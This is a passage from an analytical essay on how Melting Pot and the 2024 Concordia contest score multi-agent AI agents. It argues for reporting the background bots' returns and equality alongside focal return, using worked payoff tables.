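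That rules out total return as the single measure for the whole suite, but it doesn't justify leaving out the bots' returns in every game. Only four of the 21 games in the first release are purely competitive, and a clear majority of the version 2.0 scenarios have mixed incentives. In a zero-sum game with *m* focal players and *n* bots, the bots' average return is always −*m*/*n* times the focal average, so reporting it would add no information. In a mixed-motive game, two visitors can earn the same return but have very different effects on the bots' returns, and reporting the bots' average as well would show the difference.

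All four games in the 2023 contest were mixed-motive, so the zero-sum problem did not arise. The organisers could have ranked teams by total return, which was already their definition of social welfare.

A harder objection to answer is that readers want a single clear number. If the bots' returns are measured separately, the two measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and someone must then decide how to weight them. But leaving out the bots' returns is also a decision about weighting, because it gives them a weight of zero.

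### Background return and equality

The background per-capita return is the mirror image of the focal one. With *n* = *N* − *m* bots, it is

(1/*n*) · Σ (1 − *c*ᵢ) · E[*R*ᵢ],

so the sum now skips the focal players. Leibo and colleagues suggest that effects on the bots may indicate how trained agents would affect people. They have in mind side effects that spare the focal population and fall on everyone else, which economists call negative externalities. A low background return is not enough to show harm, since some bots earn little in any company. The useful comparison is between different focal populations in the same scenario.

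Their other measure, positive-income equality, shows how evenly the bots' returns are spread. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

*Q* = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |*r*ᵢ⁺ − *r*ⱼ⁺|) / (2*n* · Σᵢ *r*ᵢ⁺).

Here *r*ᵢ⁺ is bot *i*'s return, with negative returns replaced by zero. Suppose four bots earn 8, 4, 4 and 0 points. The differences within the six pairs add up to 24, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 48. The bots' total is 16, so the denominator is 2 × 4 × 16 = 128. Equality is therefore 1 − 48/128, or about 0.63.

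Leibo and colleagues describe a scale from 0, when only one bot earns anything, to 1, when all earn the same. But their printed formula gives 1/*n* in the first case, or 0.25 with four bots, so the minimum depends on the number of bots.

Equality also doesn't measure how much the bots earn. If a visitor halves every return in the example, to 4, 2, 2 and 0, equality stays the same. A bot that loses 100 points counts the same as one that earns nothing, and if no bot has a positive return, the formula divides by zero. With a single bot, equality is 1 whenever that bot earns anything. The measure is useful only alongside the background return and with several bots.

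### What the 2021 measurements found

Leibo and colleagues calculated both measures for the selfish and prosocial versions of their agents. On average, the bots earned more with the prosocial version of each algorithm. The researchers call this unsurprising, since prosocial agents trained on other players' rewards as well as their own. But those players were the agents' training partners, so the result shows that the benefit often carried over to strangers.

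Prosocial training looked like a failure in visitor mode when judged by focal return alone, but the background bots' returns suggest that part of what the prosocial visitors gave up went to the bots.

The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games. Prosocial agents had learned poorly in these games, and an agent that can't do its share of the work is a poor partner whatever reward it was trained on. In Collaborative Cooking, no agent of either kind beat random play in self-play, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether selfish or prosocial agents treat strangers better.

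Prosocial agents usually did not reduce equality among the bots, but they reduced it slightly in Chicken in the Matrix, where two players who both defect get the worst outcome. The bots' average return rose greatly, but Leibo and colleagues think that not every bot could find a prosocial player to partner with or exploit, so those that did pulled ahead of the rest.

These results come only from visitor and half-and-half scenarios. Leibo and colleagues left out the purely competitive games, and they left out all resident scenarios because those contain few bots. The analysis therefore could not show harm done by a focal majority.

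Having few bots is a good reason to leave out the equality measure, which is meaningless for one bot and not very informative for two. It is a weaker reason to leave out the average return, because the testers could average over more episodes. The average return matters because an outnumbered bot may depend almost entirely on how the focal players treat it. In the linear public-goods game with seven players and *r* = 2, each bot loses 0.29 points if one focal player stops contributing, while a lone bot loses 1.71 if all six focal players stop.

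### Three scores compared

The table uses the version 2.0 payoffs of Prisoner's Dilemma to show what different scores would reward in each mode. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The table assumes that eight players meet at random, all the bots cooperate and focal players can recognise each other. The numbers are average points per encounter, calculated from the payoffs and not measured in the game.

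| Focal behaviour | Focal return | Background return | Return of all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visitor cooperates | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One visitor defects | 5.00 | 2.57 | 2.88 |
| Six residents cooperate with everyone | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Six residents defect on bots only | 3.57 | 0.43 | 2.79 |

When only focal return is counted, defecting on the bots raises the score in both modes. The visitor gains more from it than each resident does, because the visitor meets only bots. But each bot loses six times as much in resident mode, because six of the seven other players defect on it rather than one. The 2021 analysis left out resident mode, where the bots' losses in this example are most severe.

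Cooperation raises the average return of all players in both modes, though only slightly. A visitor that defects lowers this average by 0.13 points, which a short test could miss. In the linear game with *r* = 2, this score would also favour contributing in both modes, since every contribution raises the total.

A third possibility is to rank agents by focal return but disqualify those that harm the bots too much. This requires a reference point, such as what the bots earn when they fill every slot, which is 3 points in the table. If the limit were an average loss of 1 point per bot, the residents could defect in at most 39% of their encounters with bots. The visitor could defect every time, because the loss is spread across its seven hosts and averages only 0.43 points each.

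Limiting the harm each focal player does would have the opposite effect. The bots lose 3 points per encounter because of the visitor and an average of 0.86 because of each resident, so a limit of 1 point would restrain the visitor but not the residents. Protecting the bots in both modes would require both limits, and developers choosing agents by focal return would still have a reason to allow harm up to those limits.

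Whether free riding counts as harm also depends on the reference point. In the linear game, four generous bots grouped with three free riders each get 0.86 points less than they would in a group of seven generous bots, but no less than they would get from their own four contributions alone.

None of the three scores would do much to detect exploitation of the altruistic bots in scenario 0 of Clean Up. These bots rarely eat, so their own return is probably low whoever visits, and exploiting them would barely change it. Total return might even be higher with visitors that only eat, since four bots are already cleaning and any apple a visitor collects adds to the total. A measure of equality across all players, not just among the bots, would capture the difference between those who clean and those who eat.

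### Aggressive and free-riding bots

Counting every bot's return equally has a serious drawback, because some bots earn their return at the focal players' expense. The public scenarios listed in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* include defectors in Prisoner's Dilemma, free riders in Clean Up and aggressors in Territory: Rooms. Suppose six residents meet two bots that always defect, under the same assumptions as before:

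| Residents' behaviour | Focal return | Background return | Return of all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 2.14 | 4.43 | 2.71 |
| Cooperate with each other, defect on the bots | 2.43 | 1.00 | 2.07 |

The average over all players is higher when the residents let the bots exploit them. Something similar could happen in Territory, where a resource gives the same reward whoever owns it, but shooting can destroy it permanently. If an invader arrives, the total reward may be highest when the residents give up their resources without a fight.

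Melting Pot's bots do not learn during a test, so giving in to them does not make them more demanding later. Outside the test, giving in might have that effect. For example, a driver who finds that a company's cars always give way has a reason to cut in more often. A total of all players' rewards over one episode would not include this effect. Focal return, which leaves out the bots' rewards, has the advantage of giving agents a reason to resist.

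A limit on harm works better than a total in this example. Bots that always defect earn 1 point per encounter among themselves and also earn 1 when residents defect on them, so by that standard the residents do them no harm. The limit would restrict defecting on cooperators without requiring anyone to cooperate with defectors. It works less well in Territory, where residents may have to remove an aggressor to protect their rooms, which could leave the aggressor with less than it would earn among other aggressors.

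The designers could leave aggressive bots out of the count, since they know what they trained each bot to do. But reciprocators that never forgive would be hard to classify, and it isn't obvious whether to count their returns.

The objection is a convincing reason not to use total return as the main score, but a much weaker reason not to publish each scenario's background return next to the focal return. Readers who know how the bots behave can interpret a low background return as a sign that the focal players resisted, if the bots are defectors, or exploited them, if the bots are cooperators.

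### The Concordia contest

After the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues recommended studying the effect on background players, and expected a successor contest to use the lessons from 2023. The successor was the 2024 contest for language-model agents. Its worlds ran on Concordia, a framework that works much like a tabletop role-playing game. Players state in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. Smith and colleagues kept both resident and visitor modes, for much the same purposes as in Melting Pot.

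It is less clear whose returns the contest scored. Smith and colleagues call their protocol, which counts cooperators among all players, an ideal that the contest could only approximate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, gives average returns as the basis for ranking submissions. The appendix to the contest report describes cooperation scores based on individual returns, and its analysis uses the focal agents' average performance. So in practice the contest appears to have scored the focal agents' own results, as Melting Pot does.

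The organisers again relied on the scenarios to connect those results with cooperation. They designed most scenarios to reward mutual gain. They expected defection to help the defector in the short term but usually to lower its return in the end, which had not been true of every 2023 scenario. Some of the final scenarios were deliberate exceptions, with uncooperative background players included to test whether agents could adapt.

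There is some evidence that the design worked. Smith and colleagues had a language model rate the agents' behaviour for traits such as fairness and empathy, and agents with higher ratings tended to earn more. However, these ratings don't measure what the other players received. Some participants also complained that measures such as the Elo ratings did not always match their intuitions about cooperation.

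Several teams still looked for advantages that had little to do with mutual gain. The agent Sherlock tried to identify potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret AIgent tried to detect its own clones so that they could cooperate. The team behind peace_agent called its strategy adversarial and the contest zero-sum, although the organisers had designed the contest around mutual gain. Recognising one's own side did not bring the success it had in 2023, at least for these entries. In the first round of the evaluation, Secret AIgent came 20th and Sherlock 23rd out of 26 agents, including a baseline.

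Smith and colleagues also changed the scale, setting 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario, so that an agent's score no longer depended on which other agents took part. The average score was 0.43. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a results page from March 2025, reports that 15 submissions beat the best baseline. Smith and colleagues found only five that were significantly better than their baseline, the "rational agent".

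The final round put leading agents in games with each other, and the rankings changed. MegaMind, which had come first in the earlier round, came last of six by Elo and fourth by the other three ranking methods. The overall winner, taehun_cgcal, had come fourth in that earlier round. Its developer had designed it to look for common ground with the other players while considering its own expected profit.

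When submissions play each other, the background players' returns also matter in a new way, because those players are other teams' agents. But a relative ranking such as Elo can give a team a reason to lower its rivals' scores, so these games do not by themselves encourage concern for the other players.

Later work has not settled the question either. Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 contest in 2025 and recommended more complete labels for what each scenario demands, but they still estimated prosocial abilities from focal returns. In their 2026 language-model experiments, Guo, Fang and colleagues compared the returns of all five models in a mixed group, but they had no fixed background population, so they could not measure how different focal agents would have affected the same background players.
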